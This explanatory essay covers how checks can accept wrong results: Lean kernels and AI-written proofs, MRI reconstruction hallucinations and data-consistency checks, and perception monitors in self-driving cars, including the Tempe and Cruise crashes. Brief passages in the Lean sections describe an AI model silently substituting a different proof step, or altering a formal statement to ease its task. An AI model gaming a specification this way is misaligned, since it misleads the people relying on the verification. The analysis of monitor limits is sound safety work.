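A formal proof can also establish a theorem without confirming the argument in the accompanying paper. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a Lean proof at the same time. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

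If the formal statement is right, Lean code that the kernel accepts proves the theorem, even if its argument differs from the paper's. But the kernel's acceptance doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct, which matters to readers who want to understand the result or reuse part of that argument. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean only has to produce code the kernel accepts, so it can silently replace a faulty step with a different one that works.

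Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. Their result rules out a program that translates all mathematical texts faithfully, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking one short statement.

Two proofs from December 2026 also show that verifying a theorem does not verify every argument for it. OpenAI's repository now contains two arguments that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is an ordinary sphere in the stricter sense that calculus requires. As Morrison (2026) writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, one argument has a Lean proof, so the conjecture is disproved. The other uses methods that Morrison helped to invent.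 It has no Lean proof yet and could still contain a mistake, so Morrison has started a project to formalize it.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted even though it was invalid. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually gives 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on part of an unusual definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and hence anything else. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

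The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that someone else had written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the week-old version that Kumar used had a different one, and the proof exploited both. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the repair, therefore advised people who must guard against malicious proofs to update both programs.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the case as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, knew of no independent checker that had caught an error the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught them all. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, although the mistakes came from a deliberate search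 for bugs, not from false proofs that someone had tried to publish.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command checks a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who created the kernel, reports not having seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

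### Software that meets its specification

Con-leche's proof shows only that everything the checker accepts has a model in set theory, assuming that set theory is consistent. A checker that rejected every proof would satisfy the same theorem, so the evidence that con-leche is useful comes from running it. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The theorem also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk from compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the new version follows the same checking algorithm.

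The proof for any verified program covers only the property in its specification. De Moura's talk describes lean-zip, an AI-written Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing the result always returns the original data. The theorem applies only to data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about one gigabyte, although the talk introduces the proof as holding "for every possible input".

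The theorem would also be true of a program whose compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. It doesn't guarantee that other programs can open the compressed files, that the decompressor handles damaged files sensibly, or that compression or decompression is fast. The AI-written library did pass zlib's test suite. Users still depend on tests for any property the theorem doesn't cover.

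A specification can sometimes determine the output completely. De Moura wrote a simple three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree of data. An AI model then wrote a version that avoids a common cause of crashes on deep trees, and proved that it always gives the same result as the original. The code and proof together took about 70 lines. Here the specification is the simple function itself, so a wrong result can pass only if that function is wrong too, and a person can check three lines much more easily than 70. The proof doesn't cover speed or memory use.

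### Checking the statement

Running more kernels can't reveal that a statement is wrong, because each kernel checks the proof against the same statement. For example, in *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland examined 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 descriptions on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

One remedy is for people to settle the formal statement before an AI model starts on the proof, so that the model can't make its task easier by changing it. Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of formal statements of open conjectures, which lets experts examine them before anyone has a proof. Getting the statement right is still demanding in some subjects. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

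Authors can also translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. The project in the lecture notes, which formalized a paper about elementary functions, used OpenAI's Codex for this and a different system to search for proofs. A back-translation can miss the same subtlety as the first translation, particularly if the model translates a familiar-looking formula according to its usual meaning. In the prime number project, a careless translation of n^(3/2) would have restored the intended formula and hidden the mistake.

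Proving easy consequences of a definition gives more direct evidence. Anyone who suspects a theorem is vacuous can try to prove that something satisfies its hypotheses. The number 5 satisfies the hypotheses of the correct theorem about odd primes, but nothing satisfies those of the version with p = 4. To test the definition for the repeating sequence, an author could try to prove that some sequence has a shortest period of 3. The attempt fails at once because 0 counts as a shorter period under the definition.

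The same method can test the long definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a formal definition of it that gives any other number is wrong. But a wrong definition could still satisfy every known fact of this kind.

By default, Lean can treat an undeclared name as a new variable, so a typo may change a statement without triggering an error message. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off, which takes one line at the top of a file.

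## Reconstructed images that match the measurements

An MRI scanner records radio signals from the body, and a program calculates an image from them. To test the image, a second program simulates a scan of a patient who looks exactly like it and compares the result with the recorded signals. This is called a *data-consistency check*. If the simulation describes the scanner correctly and the signals differ by more than noise can explain, the image is wrong. But a wrong image can also pass the check, because the measurements may not contain enough information to rule it out.

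### Two pixels and one sensor

Researchers write the measurement as y = Ax + e, where x is the list of pixel values in the true image, y is the numbers the scanner records, e is noise, and the matrix A describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements. Reconstruction means finding x from y. If y has fewer numbers than x, infinitely many images fit the measurements, even without noise.

The smallest example has two pixels and a sensor that measures only their sum. If the true image is (7, 3), the sensor reads 10. A reconstructed image of (5, 5) also sums to 10, so it matches the measurement exactly even though both pixels are wrong.

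The *null space* of A is the set of changes to an image that leave the measurements unchanged. In this example it contains every change of the form (t, −t), which adds an amount to one pixel and takes the same amount from the other. Any image splits into a part that the measurements determine and a null-space part that they don't:

(7, 3) = (5, 5) + (2, −2).

The first part accounts for the whole measurement of 10, and the second adds nothing to it.

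In MRI, each recorded number gives the strength of one wave pattern, and the image is the sum of all the patterns. Scanners skip many of these measurements to save time. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) estimates that a fully sampled scan would take several hours, compared with the few minutes patients usually spend in the scanner. For an image of 65,536 pixels, recording a quarter of the patterns leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions, three quarters of the number of pixels.

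If z is in the null space of A, then A(x + z) = Ax. The true image x and the false image x + z produce identical simulated measurements, so the check must accept both or reject both. If it allows enough noise to accept every true image, it catches no pure null-space errors. A stricter limit doesn't help, because if it rejected 5% of true images whose scans happened to be noisy, it would also reject 5% of the false ones.

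### Filling in the missing part

To choose among the images that fit, a program needs a *prior*, or assumptions about what images look like. Older methods use simple rules, such as favoring smooth areas with few edges. Neural networks learn a prior from example images. If the left pixel was 4 units brighter than the right one in every training image, a network could learn this and correctly reconstruct (7, 3) from a sum of 10. It would also return (7, 3) for a patient whose true image was (5, 5).

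A prior can be good enough to fill in the missing part correctly. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, shrank pictures of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and trained a network to restore them. Each small picture matched only one original in the collection. The network restored the first 100 test pictures without inventing anything, even though the training data had left out the digits 1, 3 and 4. When the team added noise, some small pictures became indistinguishable and the networks began to produce false digits, such as a 9 in place of a 4, with more false digits as the noise increased.

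When several images fit the same measurements, a method that is accurate on one of them must be wrong on another. Suppose (7, 3) and (5, 5) are the only two realistic images that fit. A method that returns (7, 3) is exactly right for a patient whose true image is (7, 3), but for a patient whose true image is (5, 5), it shows a difference of 4 between pixels that are equal. Returning (6, 4) halves the largest error but is wrong for both patients. The two images are √8, or about 2.8, apart, so no method can guarantee an error below half that distance, about 1.4.

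In *The Troublesome Kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result that allows for noise. If a detail barely affects the measurements and a method accurately reconstructs an image containing it, the method will also add the detail when reconstructing the same image without it. A method that is highly accurate on a set of test images may therefore still invent details in others.

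### Hallucination maps

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, used the split between the two parts to show where a prior has misled a program. Suppose a program reconstructs the two pixels as (9, 2):

| | Whole image | Measured part | Null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| True image | (7, 3) | (5, 5) | (2, −2) |
| Reconstruction | (9, 2) | (5.5, 5.5) | (3.5, −3.5) |
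| Difference | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |

The last two entries in the bottom row are the *hallucination maps*. A program can calculate the measured map for any patient, because the sensor's reading of 10 determines (5, 5). It can also correct the measured error by changing the reconstruction to (8.5, 1.5), which adds up to 10. The null-space error of (1.5, −1.5) remains, and calculating it requires the true image. Researchers can therefore use the null-space map to compare methods on known images, but a hospital can't use it to screen a new scan.

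The definition covers only what a program adds. The reconstruction (5, 5) adds nothing in the null space, so the map is blank even though the image is wrong.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated MRI scans that recorded a third of the wave patterns. They trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains. On other adult brains, it made visibly smaller null-space errors than two methods that did not learn from examples. On images of children with epilepsy, taken with different scanners, the advantage disappeared and the network produced false structures. The team designed the simulation to demonstrate the maps rather than to imitate a real scanner closely.

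Researchers can disagree about which regions are hallucinated even when they have the true image. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) used Bhadra's maps to tune a different detector, and treats some disagreement between the maps and the detector as expected.

### A face that shrinks to the right pixels

*PULSE* (2020) describes a program that turns a tiny, blocky photo of a face into a large, sharp one. The program searches the faces an image generator can produce for one that matches the small photo when shrunk. At most, it enlarges 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024, so each original pixel constrains little more than the average of 4,096 new ones. The program has already tested for agreement with the small photo, so a data-consistency check on the result would only repeat that test.

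In June 2020 a user gave PULSE a low-resolution photo of Barack Obama, and the program returned the face of a white man. Shrinking that face produces almost the same pixels as the low-resolution photo. Many people could recognize Obama in the small photo because they had seen other pictures of him, prior knowledge that PULSE lacked.

The generator's training photos included many white faces, which probably made the error more likely. A more balanced collection might produce a wider range of faces, but the small photo still wouldn't determine which one was right.

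### False anatomy in MRI scans

In medicine, a wrong detail can lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* reproduces two published examples. In one, the reconstruction adds a fold to the surface of a brain. In the other, it removes the evidence of a torn meniscus, a piece of knee cartilage.

The fastMRI challenge of 2020 asked research teams to reconstruct brain images from scans with most of the data removed. The organizers had the complete scans, so they could compare each entry with a reliable image. Some entries contained false anatomy, including a blood vessel that wasn't in the complete scan and a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft. Iagaru and colleagues note that such errors appeared even among the highest-ranked entries.

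*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) reports that six radiologists judged the entries, mainly on how well they showed signs of disease. Their opinions were mixed on images made from an eighth of the data and on a separate test of how well the methods worked on unfamiliar data. The organizers named AI-generated hallucinations as a problem that needed more research.

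Hospitals now use commercial versions of this technology. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of one, Deep Resolve Boost, by Hakim and colleagues. In that study, 95.7% of the accelerated sequences (each a series of images within an examination) had image quality at least as good as a standard scan's. But 84.8% had new artifacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease.

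An artifact can also be a streak or band that no radiologist would mistake for tissue, so the 84.8% figure doesn't measure how often the method invents anatomy. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, another clinical comparison, is more reassuring. It reports no significant difference in how radiologists rated artifacts in fast and conventional scans, and no clear case in which the fast scan hid disease.

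### Scanners that replaced digits

Programs can also make convincing substitutions without learning anything from examples. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox office scanners changed the numbers in documents. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that sixes became eights and vice versa. On one building plan, a room dimension of 21.11 came out as 14.13.

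The cause was the JBIG2 compression method. To make files smaller, the scanner stored a small patch of the page once and reused it wherever it found a similar patch. *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* explains that the scanner accepted a reused patch if the resulting error was not "too high". A small 6 and a small 8 differ in only a few pixels, so the wrong digit could stay within that limit. The wrong digit also looked sharp, since the scanner had copied it from elsewhere on the page, so there was no blur to warn the reader.

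Unlike an accelerated MRI scanner, the office scanner had recorded the correct digit before replacing it, so a stricter similarity test or turning off this compression would have preserved it. Xerox initially told customers that the fault occurred only if they had changed two settings, according to HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*. Kriesel then reproduced it on the factory settings, as Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings* reports. Comparing a scan with the paper original catches the error, but only if someone has kept the original.

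### Errors in diffusion-based reconstruction

Many newer methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. In reconstruction, each step first makes the image more like those the model was trained on, then corrects it towards agreement with the measurements. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, point out that false details can enter in the first part of a step. The correction can't remove any that lie in the null space.

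In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) planted such details. They took 1,450 brain images, degraded them to resemble scans from cheap low-field scanners, and reconstructed them with a common diffusion method. They then altered the method to produce false structures in chosen patches, some that conflicted with the measurements and some that agreed with them. The table gives the average squared errors inside the patches.

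| Reconstruction | Error against the measurements | Error against the true image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| False structures that conflict with the measurements | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| False structures that agree with the measurements | 0.003 | 0.041 |

A data-consistency check could catch many conflicting structures. The structures in the bottom row fit the measurements twice as well as the ordinary reconstructions, so a limit strict enough to reject a typical structure from that row would also reject most ordinary reconstructions. The team planted these errors, so the experiment shows what can pass the check but not how often diffusion models make such errors unprompted.

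Jin and colleagues tried to reduce unprompted errors by making the first part of each step more cautious. They compared the new version with the original on three tasks, using 1,000 face photos for each. Three readers looked at every pair of reconstructions, first without the true photo and then, in a separate study, with it. The table counts the photos for which a majority of readers preferred one version.

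| Task | Without the true photo: new version, original | With the true photo: new version, original |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing square | 68, 6 | 102, 10 |
| Remove a uniform blur | 7, 6 | 25, 4 |
| Remove motion blur | 2, 4 | 23, 5 |

Across the two blur tasks, readers without the true photo preferred the new version nine times and the original ten times. With the true photo, they preferred the new version 48 times and the original nine times. Readers could seldom tell which face was more faithful until they knew what the person looked like.

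The improvement was small, since readers had no majority preference for at least 88% of the photos in every test, and it was less clear on a broader collection of pictures. On all three tasks, the original version scored better on a standard measure of realism, which compares the statistics of reconstructed and real photos, so a developer who selected methods by realism alone would have chosen the less faithful one.

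Iagaru and colleagues instead calculated how accurate any method could be with the available measurements. They studied a diffusion model that sharpens Sentinel-2 satellite images from 10-metre pixels to 2.5-metre pixels. They cut 179 pairs of sharp and coarse images into more than 160,000 small patches. For each coarse patch, they searched for the two most different sharp patches that matched it. As in the two-pixel example, the worst error of any method is at least half the distance between these two sharp patches.

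The diffusion model's errors came close to that limit, which suggests that it usually predicted something near the middle of the possibilities. Such predictions avoid the largest errors but make the image less sharp. The true limit may be higher, because the collection contains only some of the possible landscapes.

### Testing a single detail

The same search failed for MRI. Among more than 16,500 brain images, Iagaru and colleagues found no two whose measurements were close enough to confuse when the scanner records about an eighth of the data. They therefore devised a test that a radiologist could apply to one suspicious or possibly missing detail:

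1. Take the detail, such as a cyst, from another patient's image.
2. Remove the part of it that the scanner would record, so that only the null-space part remains.
3. Paste the remainder into the reconstruction and blend the edges.
4. Look at the result. If it still looks like a real cyst, the scan can't show whether this patient has one. If it no longer does, a cyst of that kind would have left a trace in the measurements.

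A cyst near the centre of the brain and several blood vessels still looked real after the second step. When the team simulated a scan of the image with the pasted cyst and reconstructed it with a network, the cyst disappeared. If a patient had that cyst, the network's image would omit it and a data-consistency check would not detect the omission. A mass from another scan changed much more in the second step, because the scanner would record a considerable part of it. The team were unsure whether what remained still looked realistic.

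This test doesn't require the true image, but an expert has to spend time on each detail. It works only if A is known and the measurement is linear, as in y = Ax + e, and it gives no information about details that nobody thinks to test.

### More measurements and more opinions

Additional measurements are the most direct remedy. In the two-pixel example, a second sensor that reports the left pixel alone would read 7 and leave (7, 3) as the only possible image. Repeating the first measurement would reduce the effect of noise but not the null space. For an MRI image of 65,536 pixels, two scans leave 49,152 dimensions undetermined if they record the same quarter of the wave patterns, and 32,768 if they record different quarters.

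Complete scans take up the scanner time that acceleration was meant to save. They are feasible for some examinations, since hospitals collected them for fastMRI with standard methods. But longer scans cost more and give patients more time to move, which blurs the image.

A second scan of a different type can settle particular doubts. In the two patients with false marks in the temporal lobes, other sequences, including detailed 3D images, confirmed there was no lesion. Some staff at the hospital in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* prefer to combine fast and conventional sequences for this reason, although doing so loses some of the time saved. A second scan could still repeat an error if it skipped the same patterns and the program filled them in with the same prior.

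*Uncertainty maps* need no extra scanning, but they take more computing time. A diffusion model reconstructs the same scan many times from different random noise, and a program marks the pixels that vary. Suppose two pixels are known only to sum to 10. If the reconstructions alternate between (7, 3) and (3, 7), the map correctly shows that both pixels are uncertain. If the prior produces (5, 5) every time, the map shows no uncertainty and the error remains. Iagaru and colleagues warn that these maps can make a false detail look certain, because nobody can yet guarantee that a model's reconstructions include all the realistic possibilities and no unrealistic ones.

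Radiologists can reject anatomy that makes no sense and compare an image with the patient's symptoms and earlier scans. They are much less reliable when they have only a realistic image. Kim and colleagues mixed images containing planted structures with ordinary reconstructions and asked two experts to identify them. The experts were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When two experts marked the hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa.

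Kim and colleagues also used their planted errors to train programs to detect hallucinations without the true image. Such a detector relies on its own learned prior about which structures tend to be false, so it cannot tell a real cyst from an invented one when both look the same and fit the same measurements.

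## Driving systems that see what they expect

A self-driving car also has to infer what is around it from incomplete measurements, within a fraction of a second. Its *perception system* turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser light) into a list of nearby objects. Each object has a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a box that marks its position and size. Other software predicts where each object will go and plans the car's path around it.

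A car on the road has no independent record of what is around it, so it can't check its list of objects against one. It can only compare the list with its earlier lists, compare one sensor with another, and check the list against basic facts about how objects behave.

### Rules about boxes

Developers use several rules of this kind. Each catches some errors, accepts others, and can reject a correct output.

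| Rule | Error it catches | Error it accepts | Correct output it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't flicker in and out | A car missed in one frame | A car missed in every frame | A cyclist who passes behind a van |
| Objects keep their class | A van that briefly becomes a bus | A person classed as a vehicle throughout | A person who gets on a bicycle |
| Boxes don't overlap heavily | Three boxes around one car | One box around two cars | Closely parked cars seen from one end |
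| Objects move in possible ways | A car that jumps ten metres between frames | A false object that moves smoothly | A car knocked sideways in a crash |
| Camera and lidar agree | A truck that only one of them detects | A pedestrian both miss | An object outside one sensor's view |

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote such rules as short programs called *model assertions*. Each takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number, with 0 meaning that it flags no error. Their sample program for comparing sensors counts the lidar boxes that no camera box overlaps.

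Suppose the lidar software detects a car and a cyclist, while the camera software detects the same car and a pedestrian. The program returns 1, for the cyclist. It doesn't count the pedestrian, because it never loops over the camera boxes. A second loop would fix that, but neither version could count a person both detectors missed.

For rules about time, the developer supplies a way to recognize the same object in different frames, a list of properties that should stay constant, and a duration T. The software reports any object that changes class, or that appears, disappears and reappears within T seconds. It can also suggest corrections, such as the object's most common class. Retraining a detector on corrected street video raised its score on a standard accuracy measure from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels.

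These rules need closely spaced frames. The team couldn't use the flicker rule on nuScenes, a collection of recordings for self-driving car research, because it has only two frames a second.

### Learning what is normal

Someone has to think of each of these rules and write it. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, instead used existing data to estimate what normal objects look like. Their system, Fixy, can look for objects that people missed when labelling recordings for training:

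1. A developer chooses features to measure, such as the volume of a box and the speed of an object.
2. Fixy estimates from existing labels how common each value is for each class of object.
3. A detection model processes the recording, and Fixy sets aside every detected object that people have already labelled.
4. Fixy ranks the remaining objects by how normal their features are. The most normal come first, because they are most likely to be real.

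In the paper's example, the model detects an unlabelled truck in two successive frames. The boxes have volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres, and the truck moves at 2 metres per second. If the likelihoods of these three values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the truck's score is the average of their logarithms:

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.

Fixy looks for the detection model's mistakes by reversing the ranking, so that the strangest objects come first. A false object with a normal size and speed would then rank near the bottom, and a real but unusual vehicle could rank near the top.

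### Precision and catch rate

*Precision* is the share of a check's flags that mark real errors. A check can have high precision and still miss nearly all the errors. If 49 of a check's 50 flags are correct, its precision is 98%. It has caught 82% of the errors if the data contain 60, but only 5% if they contain 1,000.

The two papers mostly measured precision:

| Method | Errors it looks for | Precision | Catch rate |
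|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker rule (2020) | Detector errors | 96% of 50 flags | Unknown |
| Rule against brief appearances (2020) | Detector errors | 88% of 50 flags | Unknown |
| Overlap rule (2020) | Detector errors | 100% of 50 flags | Unknown |
| Camera–lidar agreement (2020) | Detector errors | 98% of 50 flags | Unknown |
| Same-class rule (2020) | Wrong classes in human labels | Not given | 4 of 32 (12.5%) |
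| Fixy (2022), Lyft recordings | Objects missing from human labels | 69% of top 10 flags | Unknown |
| Fixy (2022), private recordings | Objects missing from human labels | 76% of top 10 flags | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Fixy (2022), Lyft recordings | Detector errors | 82% of top 10 flags | Unknown |

Neither paper gives a catch rate for the detector's own errors, which matter most on the road. The 12.5% comes from a test on human labels. A labelling company had drawn 469 boxes on random frames of street video, and 32 had the wrong class. The rule that an object must keep the same class caught four of those 32. The rule can't catch a label that is wrong in every frame, or one on an object that appears in only one labelled frame.

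Fixy's 75% comes from a single 15-second scene. Kang and colleagues believe the scene is typical of their larger collection, but one scene is weak evidence. The 69% precision on Lyft's recordings probably overstates Fixy's precision in ordinary use, because it covers only the 32 of 46 scenes in which the team had found errors. In the other 14 scenes, every flag would presumably have been a false alarm. If Fixy flagged as many objects per scene there, its precision over all 46 scenes would be about 48%.

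Developers often look for errors by reviewing the outputs in which a model has the least confidence. Both methods found errors that this approach would miss. Some errors flagged by the 2020 rules were in boxes around the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence scores, and Fixy found errors in predictions with scores as high as 95%.

### Modules that check each other

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, measured both precision and catch rate, using a simulator that records the true position of every object. They monitored Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has separate detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fourth module that merges their results. The team compared every pair of these four outputs in three ways, making 18 tests:

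- The number test fails if the two outputs contain different numbers of objects in the area both cover.
- The position test fails if two matching objects are at least 2.5 metres apart.
- The class test fails if two matching objects have different classes.

The simplest monitor reported a fault whenever any test failed. It was right about whether a fault existed in 89% of the samples. Most of the monitors, including this one, had a precision above 90% and a catch rate above 80%.

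Identifying the faulty part was harder. The team's preferred monitor used training data to estimate how reliable each test was and how often each fault occurred. It identified only 67% of the faults present, though about 85% of the faults it reported were real. It was also worse than the simplest monitor at detecting whether anything was wrong, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm.

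The catch rates may be too high. The number test compares only totals, so a detector that misses a pedestrian and reports a nonexistent car still has the right number of objects. The team decided which outputs were really faulty by using the same three tests to compare each output with the simulator's record. In that comparison, too, the number test would not count the pedestrian as a missed object, although the position test might reveal the error. The training and test samples also came from the same ten simulated scenarios.

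### Faults that the tests cannot identify

Some faults stay hidden no matter how well a monitor interprets the test results. Suppose camera, lidar and radar all cover the road ahead, and a test compares each pair on whether an object is there.

| What is wrong | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| The camera software reports an object that isn't there | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
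| Lidar and radar both miss a real object | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| All three miss a real object | Agree | Agree | Agree |

When only the camera reports an object, these tests give the same results whether the camera is wrong or the other two sensors missed a real object. If all three sensors miss an object, the results are the same as when nothing is wrong.

Antonante and colleagues call a system *κ-diagnosable* if its test results always identify every fault when there are at most κ. This requires any two different sets of up to κ faults to produce different test results. The example with three sensors is 1-diagnosable because a single wrong sensor disagrees with the other two. If two sensors have the same fault, the correct one looks wrong.

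For Apollo, κ depends on what the tests can be relied on to do:

- If a test fails whenever either output is wrong, κ is 5.
- If a test can pass when both outputs are wrong, κ is 3.
- If a test can pass when only one output is wrong, κ is 0, so there is no guarantee at all.

The team says the last kind of test is the easiest to build. Two detectors trained on similar data are particularly likely to agree on a wrong output, much as independently written programs can share a bug.

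An extra scenario, in which a deer crossed the road, shows how such a gap can open and close within seconds. The radar detected the deer but the camera software did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop, but the monitor did not control the brakes. As the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. Neither the lidar software nor the camera software detected it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped. The alarm resumed when the deer came back into the radar's view.

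Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could take into account that an object is unlikely to vanish just because it leaves a sensor's view. In two real accidents, the software failed to make full use of what it had detected moments earlier.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour.

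| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
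| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned according to its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. These goals work rather like the priors in image reconstruction, which fill gaps in the measurements with what is usual.

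Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it kept discarding the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path from her movement.

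The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Until 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car's planned path also avoided the predicted path of every object, which is the main thing a planner has to check.

A rule that allowed an object's class to change only once within two seconds would have flagged the woman 4.2 seconds before the impact, when her class had gone from vehicle to unknown object and back. The car was then about 80 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

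Such a flag would have meant only that the classification was unreliable, not that someone was about to cross. If classes changed often in harmless situations, braking at every flag would have made the car unusable. The rule would also have worked only if the system kept tracking the woman as the same object after each change. If the system had started a new record each time, every record would have contained a single class and passed.

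A more direct check would have compared each prediction with where the object actually went. The software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay still or move along the next lane, and her later positions showed that both predictions were wrong.

Because of its concern about false alarms, Uber also designed the software to suppress braking for one second after recognizing a danger, while it verified the hazard, and then to slow the car only gradually if full braking could no longer prevent the collision. The operator, who was supposed to take over, had been streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

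Volvo's built-in emergency braking system was another possible safeguard, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, which suggests the delay was unnecessary, at least with the improved software. In Uber's simulation of the same crossing, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

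### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved forward again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed Quinn Emanuel's report with California's utilities regulator and attached a partly redacted copy of Exponent's analysis. Exponent found the accident too complex to have a single root cause.

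The car's software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian before the other driver hit her. According to Carrier Management's (2024) report on Exponent's findings, the software failed to locate her after the second collision. She had fallen, and little of her body besides her legs was in the lidar's view.

The car also had collision software that estimated which side of the car had been hit and how serious the impact was, then chose how to stop. One option was to pull over, away from moving traffic. Cruise says the car treated the frontal impact as a side impact and pulled forward. Pulling over can be sensible after another car has scraped the side, but it is dangerous when someone may be underneath.

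The car responded consistently with its mistaken interpretation. Its self-monitoring had found no serious hardware or software malfunction before the accident, but it checked for failed components, not for wrong conclusions. With no person located in front of the car, a check for obstacles would presumably also have passed.

Koopman (2024), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the outside investigators' reports exclude safety-engineering recommendations. But the facts in the reports suggest two checks that might have exposed the error. The simpler one uses the pedestrian's last known position. If she was close to the front of the car just before an impact and the software can't locate her afterwards, she may be underneath, so the car should not move. This rule would sometimes keep a car stopped unnecessarily, for instance when the person has walked away undetected.

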